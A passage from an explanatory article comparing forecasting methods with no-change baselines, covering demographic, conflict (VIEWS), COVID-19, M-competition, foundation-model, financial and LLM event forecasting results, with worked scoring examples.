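|---|---|---|---|
| Myrskylä, extrapolation | 0.8% | 2.9% | 1.07 |
| Schmertmann, Bayesian | 0.9% | 2.7% | 0.98 |
| De Beer, extrapolation | 1.0% | 2.9% | 0.96 |
| Ševčíková, Bayesian | 1.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 |
| Frozen rates | 1.6% | 3.3% | 1.00 |
| Least accurate of the 20 | 7.2% | 15.1% | 4.20 |

The paper ranks the Myrskylä method first because its errors are usually the smallest, but a few large misses give it a higher RMSE than frozen rates. Mikko Myrskylä co-wrote the paper. It compares only the best variant of each method, which probably gives the other methods an advantage over frozen rates, since frozen rates have only one version. The broad result was the same in United Nations data for 201 countries.

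The Myrskylä method extends the past five years' trend in fertility rates at each age for five more years, then freezes the rates. *Projecting the Contribution of Assisted Reproductive Technology to Completed Cohort Fertility* explains that this helps because frozen rates miss part of the recovery in births at older ages when women have children later. Simple extrapolations were up to 40 per cent more accurate than frozen rates for women already over 30. For women under 25, they mostly had no advantage, and the Ševčíková method did best.

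Demographers' forecasts did not become steadily more accurate as they published newer methods. In an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2018), the researchers recommended checking every new method against frozen rates or simple extrapolation. A later global forecast, *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, reports its accuracy as 1 minus the relative RMSE against frozen rates over 2007–21.

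## Do forecasts of wars and epidemics beat it?

Birth rates change slowly, but the number of people killed in fighting is zero in most places and months and can jump to thousands within weeks. For a country at peace, a no-change forecast predicts continued peace, which is nearly always right but misses every new war.

The largest tests of conflict forecasts come from VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System. Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run it and publish monthly forecasts of deaths. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts.

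### The competition of 2020–2021

In 2020 the VIEWS team invited other researchers to forecast changes in the number of deaths in state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) explains that the team asked for changes because existing models already predicted well that wars and peace would continue, but still predicted escalation and de-escalation poorly.

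Fifteen teams took part, using data up to August 2020 to forecast each month from October 2020 to March 2021, two to seven months ahead. Some made forecasts for whole countries and others for squares of Africa about 55 kilometres wide. The target was the change in the logarithm of (deaths + 1), so a rise from 10 deaths to 21 counted the same as a rise from 0 to 1.

The organisers used several scores. One was the mean squared error. Another was a new measure called TADDA (targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation):

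TADDA = average of (|actual change − forecast change| + a penalty for the wrong direction)

Every country-level entry did better than the organisers' benchmark model on both scores. But on TADDA, a no-change forecast beat all of those entries. Two of the grid-square entries beat the no-change forecast on the version of TADDA that counts "no change" as agreeing with either direction.

The organisers also combined all the entries into one weighted forecast, or ensemble. Vesco and colleagues found that it was significantly better than the average entry. Its squared error for countries was only slightly higher than that of the best entry, which nobody could have identified in advance.

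A six-month test is short enough for one war to dominate the results. Fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region restarted in November 2020, after the teams' data had ended, and killed more than 1,300 people in one month.

### Why zeros favour a forecast of no change

Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that 87 per cent of country-months have no deaths from state-based conflict, and that the figure for grid squares is 99 per cent. In such data, a forecaster who knows the exact risks can still score worse than a no-change forecast.

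If log deaths have an 87 per cent chance of staying the same next month, a 10 per cent chance of rising by 1 and a 3 per cent chance of falling by 1, the expected change is 0.10 − 0.03 = +0.07. The table compares a forecast of +0.07 with a no-change forecast, assuming that the TADDA penalty equals the size of the forecast change and applies only when deaths move in the opposite direction.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Average absolute error | TADDA |
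|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Expected change, +0.07 | 0.125 | 0.186 | 0.188 |

The informed forecast's squared error is 4 per cent lower than that of no change, but its TADDA is 45 per cent higher. It is slightly wrong in the 87 months out of 100 when nothing happens, and under TADDA those small errors outweigh its gains in the other months. On absolute error, a forecast just above zero beats no change only if a rise is more than 50 per cent likely, and TADDA's penalty can only raise that threshold. In a peaceful country the chance of war next month is almost never that high, so zero is almost always the best single forecast by these two measures, even when the danger is real.

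A presentation by VIEWS gives a similar example with numbers of deaths. A country has 1,000 deaths in one month and none in the other 49. The best constant forecast is 20 deaths a month if judged by squared error, about 0.15 by squared error in logarithms, and zero by absolute error. None of these numbers describes the risk in a given month, which is a 2 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths and a 98 per cent chance of none.

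### Forecasting probabilities

VIEWS therefore asked for probabilities in its next competition, the 2023/24 challenge. Thirteen teams submitted 24 models. The main task was to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025 with data up to April 2024. The teams also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October. They could submit up to 1,000 possible death tolls for each place and month. If 50 of the 1,000 were above zero, that meant a 5 per cent chance of violence.

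The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, y is the actual number of deaths, and 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

Forecasters get a better CRPS by reporting a small risk than by ignoring it, but the improvement is tiny when violence is rare. Suppose a square has D deaths with probability p and none otherwise. With only two possible outcomes, the CRPS is D times the Brier score, so always forecasting zero gives an average score of p × D, and forecasting the true probability gives p × (1 − p) × D.

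The improvement over forecasting zero is therefore a fraction p of the score. If all places carry the same risk, that is 13 per cent for countries and 1 per cent for grid squares. A forecaster can gain more only by working out which places are at higher risk. Someone who could narrow the violence down to 2 per cent of squares, each with a 50 per cent chance of violence, would halve the score.

### Conflictology

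Hegre and colleagues compared the entries with several simple benchmarks:

- All zeros: no deaths anywhere.
- Last value: the latest monthly death toll, with a narrow spread around it. This is the closest to an ordinary no-change forecast.
- Conflictology: each of the past twelve months' death tolls is equally likely to occur again.
- Conflictology with neighbours: the same for a grid square and the eight squares around it, which gives 108 equally likely values.
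- Twenty-year history: random draws from the past 240 months in any place.

Conflictology assumes that the range of outcomes will stay the same, while the last-value forecast assumes that the outcome itself will. Suppose a country's monthly deaths over the past year were 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 40, 12, 0, 0 and 3. The last-value forecast, treated here as a single number, is 3. Conflictology gives zero deaths a probability of 8 in 12, and 3, 5, 12 and 40 deaths a probability of 1 in 12 each.

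| Deaths next month | CRPS of last value | CRPS of conflictology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 37.0 | 30.8 |

The last-value forecast scores better only if the next figure is close to the latest one. Conflictology has no coefficients to estimate, but it gives no probability to a first outbreak in a country that has had a peaceful year. The organisers added the twelve-month versions after the challenge had begun, on the advice of its scoring committee, so they did not officially judge the entries against them. One team, Drauz and Becker, had built its entry on the same idea from the start.

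### The results

In February 2025, partway through the forecast year, PRIO reported that conflictology led the rankings for both countries and grid squares. For countries, two statistical models followed closely. For grid squares, the next best models came from a team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich and combine many decision trees.

Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), who built those tree models, report in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that the models finished the year first among all the entries for grid squares. Conflictology was a benchmark, not an entry, so the ranking does not show whether the trees had overtaken it by June 2025.

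Their models use one set of trees to estimate the chance of any deaths in a square and another, trained only on months with deaths, to estimate how many there would be if there are any. If the chance is 5 per cent, 50 of the 1,000 forecast values come from the second set and the other 950 are zero.

Mittermaier and colleagues also published the benchmarks' scores for the six test years. The table divides the CRPS of their main model by that of each benchmark, so values below 1 mean that the tree-based model did better.

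| Year | Last value | All zeros | Conflictology | Conflictology with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 2019 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 2020 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2021 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| 2022 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| 2023 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

The tree models beat every benchmark in every year, but the margin depended on the benchmark. In 2023 their score was 98 per cent lower than that of the last-value forecast, which is the ordinary no-change forecast, but only 4 per cent lower than that of a forecast of all zeros. Against the best benchmark in each year, their score was 4 to 10 per cent lower in four years and less than half a per cent lower in 2021 and 2022. The last-value forecast was the worst benchmark in all six years.

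The results for 2021 to 2023 depend heavily on a few extreme figures. For 2022, the average squared death toll divided by the average death toll is about 87,000. The largest single figure must be at least that high, so one square in one month accounted for roughly half of that year's deaths or more. This was probably the war in Tigray, with the database assigning deaths from a long campaign to one place and date. No model could have forecast such an entry, and it outweighs every other difference between forecasts. The last-value forecast for 2023, which repeated the figures for October 2022, had errors totaling about 1.5 million deaths, so the entry probably fell in that month.

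Mittermaier and colleagues ask whether such small gains matter. In simulations with equally rare violence, they took correct forecasts for violent squares and swapped some of them with all-zero forecasts from peaceful squares. Each 10 per cent swapped raised the CRPS by 0.018 to 0.027. The trees' average lead over the best benchmark was 0.007, which corresponds to placing the violence correctly in another 3 or 4 per cent of cases. This shows that the gain is meaningful in size. Its appearance in all six years is better evidence that it is not luck.

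They also ranked their main model and the five benchmarks within each country and averaged the ranks. Across all countries, the trees came fifth out of six on the CRPS. Of the 80 countries, 32 had no deaths in any test year. A forecast of zero is perfect for those countries, while the trees always assign some probability to violence. Among countries that did have deaths in a given year, the trees had the best average rank, 2.43, followed by conflictology with neighbours at 2.83. The trees were better at predicting where deaths would occur than when.

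### Trees against autoregressions

Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, compared complex models with autoregressions, which predict deaths from recent deaths alone. Across several countries and specifications, the autoregressions matched or beat the complex models. Adding structural variables often helped little or made forecasts worse. Chadefaux and Schincariol argue that this is because violence leads to more violence and comes in bursts, while conditions such as poverty change too slowly to show when it will occur.

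The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Mittermaier and colleagues compared their trees with fixed rules but not with an autoregression, which might have closed part of the small gap. They also forecast 13,110 squares, which gives a model far more cases to learn from than country-level data does, including violence in neighboring squares. To estimate whether a square would have any deaths, they tried a simple logit model, a standard equation for yes-or-no outcomes, and it did two to three times worse than the trees. So complexity seems to help in locating violence within countries.

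Both studies also find that most of the predictive power comes from past violence. Mittermaier and colleagues note that poverty, politics and similar risk factors vary too little from month to month to help much, and that detailed local data on them are often missing or late. In the 2020–21 competition, though, D'Orazio and Lin's entry, which relied on the history of violence, was the best for grid squares but did quite poorly for countries. This one result suggests that other variables may matter more at country level.

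*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer neural network that was considerably more accurate than the official VIEWS forecast and four other models up to twelve months ahead. The listed comparison models do not include a no-change forecast or conflictology, and beating VIEWS does not imply beating those. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) shows how close the VIEWS forecast can be to repeating the past. For the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023, the VIEWS map closely resembled a slightly blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, when only 7 squares had that many. The paper's own model predicted 8 such squares, though this is a single example.

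### Covid-19

Epidemics should be easier to forecast than wars, because their mechanism is better known. Each infected person infects others, so cases tend to grow or shrink by a similar percentage from week to week. Deaths also follow infections by several weeks, so rising cases help forecasters predict deaths.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting weekly forecasts from research groups in spring 2020. Its baseline was a no-change forecast, with the latest weekly count as the median at every horizon and a range whose width came from past weekly changes. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2022), Estee Cramer, Evan Ray and colleagues evaluated the forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Of the 27 models with regular submissions, about two-thirds were more accurate than the baseline. An ensemble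 of the Hub's models was the most consistently accurate. Errors grew with the horizon, and were three to five times as large twenty weeks ahead as one week ahead.

The record is weaker for COVID-19 cases, which give forecasters less advance warning than deaths do. Velma Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, examined forecasts by 24 teams for one to four weeks ahead. Most beat the baseline, and ensembles again did best. But even the most accurate forecasts were unreliable when cases were changing fast. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, ranges meant to contain the outcome 95 per cent of the time contained it less than half the time.

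### Turning points

A small example shows why an epidemic wave is hardest to forecast near its peak. Suppose weekly cases, in thousands, are 100, 150, 225, 300, 330, 300, 225, 150 and 100. One forecaster predicts no change, and another predicts that the latest percentage change will repeat. The table shows their forecasts one week ahead.

| Week | Actual | No change | Error | Same growth rate | Error |
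|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 225 | 150 | +75 | 225 | 0 |
| 4 | 300 | 225 | +75 | 338 | −38 |
| 5 (peak) | 330 | 300 | +30 | 400 | −70 |
| 6 | 300 | 330 | −30 | 363 | −63 |
| 7 | 225 | 300 | −75 | 273 | −48 |
| 8 | 150 | 225 | −75 | 169 | −19 |
| 9 | 100 | 150 | −50 | 100 | 0 |

Over the whole wave, the growth rule's RMSE is 43, against 62 for no change. But at the peak and in the week after it, the growth rule's errors are more than twice those of no change. For forecasts three weeks ahead, no change does better, with an RMSE of 152 against 340 for the growth rule. In week 3, for example, the growth rule predicts 759 for week 6, when the true figure is 300.

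The choice of baseline can therefore decide whether a model appears to succeed. One week ahead, a model with an RMSE of 50 would beat the no-change forecast but lose to the growth rule. Three weeks ahead, a model with an RMSE of 200 would easily beat the growth rule but lose to the no-change forecast. The Hub's no-change baseline was a fairly weak test one week ahead while a wave was rising or falling steadily, and a stronger one at longer horizons and near a peak.

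Models that describe infection explicitly can in principle predict a peak, because an epidemic slows as fewer people remain to infect. In practice people also change their behaviour as cases rise, and a forecaster must guess when. Human forecasters face the same problem. The forecasting website Metaculus ran a contest on the 2023/24 American flu season and combined the predictions, giving more weight to people with better records. The combined forecast put the peak too late, and came close to the true date only after the peak had passed. It still tended to predict the peak's timing and height better than an equally weighted one, possibly because experienced forecasters had more influence.

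## Do machine learning and AI forecasters beat it?

Machine-learning methods use the data to choose the form of a forecasting equation as well as its coefficients. They need many examples to do this well, but a single economic series seldom has more than a few hundred observations. Developers have got around this by training one model on thousands of series at once. Open forecasting contests held since 1982 show how much difference this made.

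### The M competitions

The M competitions are forecasting contests named after their organiser, Spyros Makridakis. For the first, in 1982, Makridakis and colleagues collected 1,001 business, economic and demographic series, withheld the latest values and had specialists forecast them. Complicated methods were no more accurate on average than simple ones such as exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent values count most. The third contest, M3, published in 2000, used 3,003 series and led to the same conclusion. Its most accurate academic entry, the Theta method, turned out to be equivalent to exponential smoothing with a drift.

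The M4 competition, in 2018, covered 100,000 series. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing, fitted to each series separately, with a neural network that learned from many series together. The six entries that used machine learning alone all did worse than a plain average of three smoothing methods, and five did worse than the naive benchmark. Entrants in M5, in 2020, forecast daily sales of thousands of products in Walmart shops. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading teams relied heavily on sequences of small decision trees, trained across many products.

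The table shows the errors in the organisers' published results divided by those of a seasonal no-change forecast. In M3 and M4, that forecast repeats the latest value after adjusting for the usual seasonal pattern. In M5, it repeats sales from the same day a week earlier. Each contest used its own error measure, so the ratios can be compared only within a row.

| Contest | Simple method | Ratio | Best machine-learning entry | Ratio |
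|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3, 2000 | Theta | 0.84 | Neural network | 0.91 |
| M4, 2018 | Average of three smoothing methods | 0.90 | Smyl's hybrid | 0.82 |
| M5, 2020 | Exponential smoothing | 0.79 | Decision trees | 0.61 |

Machine learning used to lose to simple methods and now clearly beats them, but only when experts use it. In M5, a competition to forecast shop sales, about 7.5 per cent of the 5,507 teams did better than exponential smoothing. Shop sales also suit machine learning unusually well, because thousands of products share the same weekly pattern and forecasters already know next week's prices and holidays.

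Financial markets offer neither advantage. In the M6 forecasting competition of 2022–23, teams estimated the probability that each of 100 shares and funds would rank in each fifth of the group by return. Fewer than a quarter of the 163 teams beat a forecast that gave each fifth a 20% probability.

### Pretrained networks

Time-series foundation models extend the idea of learning across series. Developers train one large network on a huge collection of series from many fields, and the network can then forecast a new series from its recent history without refitting. Google trained TimesFM, which has 200 million parameters, on about 100 billion observations. Amazon's Chronos rescales each series, sorts its values into bins, and predicts the next bin the way a language model predicts the next word.

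Pretraining could in principle remove much of the estimation error that makes a no-change forecast hard to beat, because the user estimates no parameters. Like the Minnesota prior, it supplies starting assumptions, but they come from other series instead of from an economist. These assumptions help only if the new series behaves like the ones used in training.

On general benchmarks these models win by a wide margin. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, summarise results from July 2026 on GIFT-Eval, a collection of 97 forecasting tasks. The score for each task is a quantile loss. If a model says that the outcome has a probability τ of falling below q, and the outcome is y, the loss is

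τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

If a model puts its 90 per cent level at 100, an outcome of 120 gives a loss of 18 and an outcome of 80 gives a loss of 2. GIFT-Eval averages such losses over nine levels from 10 to 90 per cent, divides the result by the loss of a seasonal no-change forecast, and takes the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks.

| Model | Score relative to seasonal no change |
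|---|---|
| Auto-ARIMA, a standard statistical method | 0.91 |
| N-BEATS, a neural network trained for each task | 0.82 |
| Moirai 2.0, pretrained | 0.52 |
| TimesFM 2.5, pretrained | 0.49 |
| Chronos-2, pretrained | 0.49 |

Some of this gap may come from how the benchmark works. When a statistical method exceeds a time limit, the benchmark replaces its result with that of the seasonal no-change forecast, which can push its ratio towards 1. The score also depends on the quality of a model's forecast ranges, so a model can halve its score without halving the error of its central forecast. Moirai's training data also included earlier stretches of the same series. But the lead is too large for these details to explain all of it.

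### Macroeconomic data

Economic series make up a small share of these networks' training data. Testing the networks on economic history is also a problem, because the training data of a network trained in 2024 may include the American unemployment figures for 2015. *MACROCAST* distinguishes two kinds of leak. The training data may include the values the model is supposed to forecast, or revised figures that nobody had at the time.

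Its developers avoided both. They trained a small network, with about a million adjustable numbers, on ten million artificial series. For each month of the test, they then adapted it using more artificial series, simulated from econometric models fitted only to data published by that month. Each adaptation took about nine minutes, but repeating the process for a network a hundred times larger would be too expensive for most institutions.

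They tested the model on 123 American series between 1999 and 2024, leaving out forecasts for the first half of 2020. The median RMSE was 0.971 times that of an AR(1) one month ahead and 0.995 times at twelve months. The model beat the AR(1) on 86 per cent of the series at one month and about 75 per cent at twelve. Chronos-2, used as released, was nearly as good. A Bayesian vector autoregression was worse than the AR(1) at most horizons.

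The gains varied widely. For the number of people in work, MACROCAST's error was 25 per cent smaller than the AR(1)'s one month ahead and 10 per cent smaller a year ahead. Employment growth is persistent from month to month, so a good model can use recent growth to forecast it. For the unemployment rate, MACROCAST's error was 4 per cent smaller than the AR(1)'s one month ahead, compared with 19 per cent smaller for both Chronos-2 and the Bayesian autoregression. A year ahead, no model was more than 1 per cent better than the AR(1) on unemployment.

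In a smaller comparison, Chen and Wang tested three models directly against no change. The models forecast monthly American inflation, growth in industrial production and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, one to twelve months ahead. One was a linear regression with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. The other two were small transformers, the type of network used in most foundation models, but neither was pretrained. The table gives each model's RMSE relative to no change, averaged over the three series and four horizons.

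| Model | 2020–2024 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised linear regression | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Transformer, month by month | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Transformer, history in year-long blocks | 0.99 | 1.05 |

The simplest model did best, beating no change by 20 per cent. That lead is less impressive than it looks, because monthly inflation and production growth are noisy, and for noisy series a forecast of the historical mean also beats no change by up to 29 per cent. Chen and Wang used revised data and designed the third model after seeing the first results, so they present the ranking as descriptive. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) similarly found that letting a neural network find nonlinear relations improved accuracy only slightly, while shrinkage was essential, when forecasting American unemployment one month ahead from a large set of indicators.

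Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) report much larger gains for New Zealand in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*. They tested three families of pretrained models on one-quarter-ahead forecasts of growth in GDP and three broad sectors from 1999 to 2024. The largest Moirai model had an RMSE 54 per cent below that of the no-change forecast for services and 66 per cent below it for goods production. TimeGPT was not significantly better than no change for any series, and Chronos was significantly better only for primary industries such as farming.

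Moirai's results are too good to take at face value. They far exceed 29 per cent, the most that even the true model can improve on no-change when the series is a first-order autoregression with positive φ. The same limit applies if the figures measure growth over the past year and each quarter's growth is independent of the last. The no-change forecast then misses both the new quarter's growth and the growth of the quarter that drops out, and a perfect model can remove only the second error. Nearly all the test period predates Moirai's release, and its training data included economic series, so it may have been trained on some of the answers. The comparison would need repeating on quarters after training ended.

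### Share-index futures and the Canadian dollar

Upadhyay ran such a test on financial markets in November 2026, with the plan fixed in advance. Upadhyay stored a digital fingerprint of the plan but did not file it with an outside registry, so the safeguard was weaker than the preregistration usual in medicine. The test used minute-by-minute prices of futures on two American share indexes, the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500, from January 2025 to spring 2026.

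Five pretrained models, including Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2.0, forecast two markets 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead. Each model received the data in four forms: prices, returns, returns scaled by recent volatility, and bars that each covered the same trading volume instead of the same length of time. This gave 160 combinations of model, horizon, data form and market. Upadhyay divided each combination's average absolute error by that of a no-change forecast and counted a win only if the ratio was 0.995 or lower and significantly below 1.

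None of the 160 beat the no-change forecast. The lowest ratio was 1.007, so the best model's errors were 0.7 per cent larger than those of no change. The ratios ran from 1.02 to 1.15 with plain prices as input, and one reached 139 with the volume bars. Hansen's test for the best of many models gave a p-value of 1.000 in both markets. In a second test on September and October 2026, after the release of every model, none of the 120 combinations beat no change, and the lowest ratio was 1.011.

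The models failed by predicting movement where none was predictable. They forecast moves about as large on the sign-randomised returns as on the real ones. In a separate check on earlier data, Upadhyay shrank each model's forecasts by whatever factor worked best in hindsight, which made them almost indistinguishable from no change. The ratios fell to between 0.997 and 1.002.

Training on the market being forecast did not solve the problem. Kronos, a model pretrained on 12 billion financial records, had a ratio of 1.72 on Nasdaq futures half an hour ahead, which worsened to 1.99 after further training on that market. A version trained from scratch on that market alone had a ratio of 1.10, or 1.08 after tuning.

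To test whether the models could find a pattern if one existed, Upadhyay built artificial series in which each minute's move had an 80 per cent chance of going the same way as the last. Five minutes ahead, a forecaster who knew the rule cut the error by 7 to 9 per cent, and most of the pretrained models cut it by 2 to 5 per cent. Thirty minutes ahead, knowing the rule cut the error by about 1 per cent, but the two models tested did 7 to 12 per cent worse than no change. When moves repeated their direction less than about 60 per cent of the time, even a forecaster who knew the rule rarely achieved a significant result, so the main test could have missed a weak pattern in real prices.

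Upadhyay cites other 2026 studies with similar findings. Konat and Sarwas found that four pretrained models did not beat the random walk on 19 bonds and currencies. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin found small and sparse gains on five American shares.

Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, tried five common machine-learning methods on the monthly average exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars. They refitted every model each month and forecast one month ahead from December 2024 to May 2026, making 18 forecasts per model.

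| Method | RMSE | Relative to no change |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0158 | 1.00 |
| Linear regression | 0.0197 | 1.25 |
| Random forest | 0.0202 | 1.28 |
| AdaBoost | 0.0225 | 1.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.0228 | 1.44 |
| XGBoost | 0.0235 | 1.49 |
| Exponential smoothing with seasons | 0.0308 | 1.95 |

The paper nevertheless reports that linear regression significantly outperformed the random walk, with a Diebold-Mariano statistic of +3.06. This contradicts the paper's table, because the statistic has the same sign as the average difference in squared errors, and 0.0158² minus 0.0197² is negative. If the table is correct, the statistic should also be negative, and linear regression was significantly worse.

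Part of its loss comes from estimation error. The regression had about 14 independent coefficients and only 83 usable months when the test began. Each estimated coefficient adds roughly 1/T to the error variance, where T is the number of months, so estimation alone would raise the variance by about 17 per cent and the RMSE by 8 per cent. The benchmark was also easy to beat because it repeated the month's average price instead of its last price.

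### Language models and event questions

Large language models can forecast outcomes with no numerical history because they can read the news. Researchers usually ask the model for the probability of an event, often after a search for recent information, and score the answer with the Brier score. The main public test, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, has two types of question in equal numbers.

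Dataset questions come from a template applied to a published series, such as share prices, economic indicators or temperatures. Many ask whether the series will be higher on a given date than it is now. For a random walk, the best forecast is 50 per cent, which always gets a Brier score of 0.25. Other series are much easier to predict. If today is unusually warm for the season, next week will probably be cooler, and a model that looks up the seasonal averages will score far better than one that always answers 50 per cent.

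Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people trade or vote on events such as elections. Each question already has a price or crowd forecast between 0 and 1, which works as a probability. The no-change forecast repeats the latest value, so if a market puts the chance of a ceasefire at 36 per cent, the forecast is 36 per cent. Forecasting that the current situation will last would instead give most new events a probability of zero.

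Beating that forecast requires knowing something the market has missed. If the true probability of an event is p, a forecaster who states f has an expected Brier score of

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the same for everyone, so a forecaster beats the price only by being closer to p. A forecaster who moves ten points away from an accurate price scores 0.01 worse on average.

### Parity with superforecasters

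In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On a preliminary table for dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

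The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values do not prove equal accuracy. The institute says that the uncertainty ranges overlap a lot and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

A larger problem is that the superforecasters and the models never answered the same questions. The superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those forecasts by adjusting for how hard each question was. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters faced many questions under time pressure and did not work in teams, as they normally would. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound. The article also points out that models can copy the market prices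 that ForecastBench gives them. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 out of 122 matched them exactly.

### Did anyone beat the price?

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis, asked how the entries compared with the market price instead of with each other. On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means that the forecaster did better. The website then converts the result to an index:

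index = 100 × [1 − √(C + result)]

where C is the average Brier score of the market price, about 0.077 in August 2026. Higher is better.

| Forecast on market questions | Result relative to price on due date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | not given | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | not given | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown in the question | +0.008 | 70.9 |
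| Repeating the price on the day forecasts are due | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.017 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | −0.022 | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than always answering 50 per cent, which would score 50. They did far better when given the price, but would have done better still by repeating it.

After Dominus corrected for multiple comparisons, 442 of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters did significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to test those two alone because other people had already singled them out. But the institute had singled out Cassi for its high score on these same questions, so Cassi's p-value is probably too low.

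Dominus describes the benchmark as the price that forecasters saw, but the count uses the price on the day forecasts were due. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days earlier, which is less accurate. An entry that repeated this older price would score worse than the benchmark and, with enough questions, would be counted among the 442. On the public leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries scored no better than the newer price, and 204 scored no better than the older one. So about a quarter of the entries beat the price they were shown, though some of that will be luck. For a system that can search the web on the due date, the newer price is the true no-change forecast.

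The size of the superforecasters' lead is also a reason for caution. Forecasters can expect to beat market prices by 0.017 in Brier score only if those prices typically miss the true probability by at least 13 percentage points. Some small markets may be that inaccurate, but half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100 per cent. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, so chance could account for much of the lead.

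The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026 in which superforecasters and current systems would answer the same questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on 19 November, Alexander (2026) says that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but still relies on the July comparison for evidence from ForecastBench.

### Live contests

On Metaculus, people and AI systems forecast the same live questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of the ten best bots against ten professional forecasters. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

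| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), AI systems held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone in August 2026. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies, had written a year earlier that language models could not match the best human forecasters.

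Neither contest compares the bots with a market price. The Financial Times made that comparison in July 2026 for the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and Dominus reports that the AI system only matched the market. In reply, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that follows market prices will also follow their mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards an end to rate rises. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and the Fed kept raising rates. This is one episode, chosen afterwards by a company that sells such forecasts, and the superforecasters beat the market largely by keeping their previous forecast.

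## Why do changing relationships and people's reactions defeat models?

A model fitted to past data, however simple or complex, forecasts well only while the relationships in those data last. New laws, technologies and habits can change them. A no-change forecast uses none of these relationships, so it regains its accuracy soon after a series settles at a new level.

### When the long-run mean moves

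A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series. *Economic Forecasting* (Hendry and Clements, 2001) lists nine sources of forecast error, including wrong equations, poor estimates and inaccurate data, and concludes that breaks in a series' long-run mean or trend do the most damage. Most models assume that a series will return towards its mean. If the mean rises, such a model forecasts a fall back towards the old one.

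Suppose a series follows a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.5 and shocks of variance 1, and its mean moves from 2 to 5. The old model forecasts

f(t+1) = 2 + 0.5 × [y(t) − 2] = 1 + 0.5 × y(t)

but the series now follows

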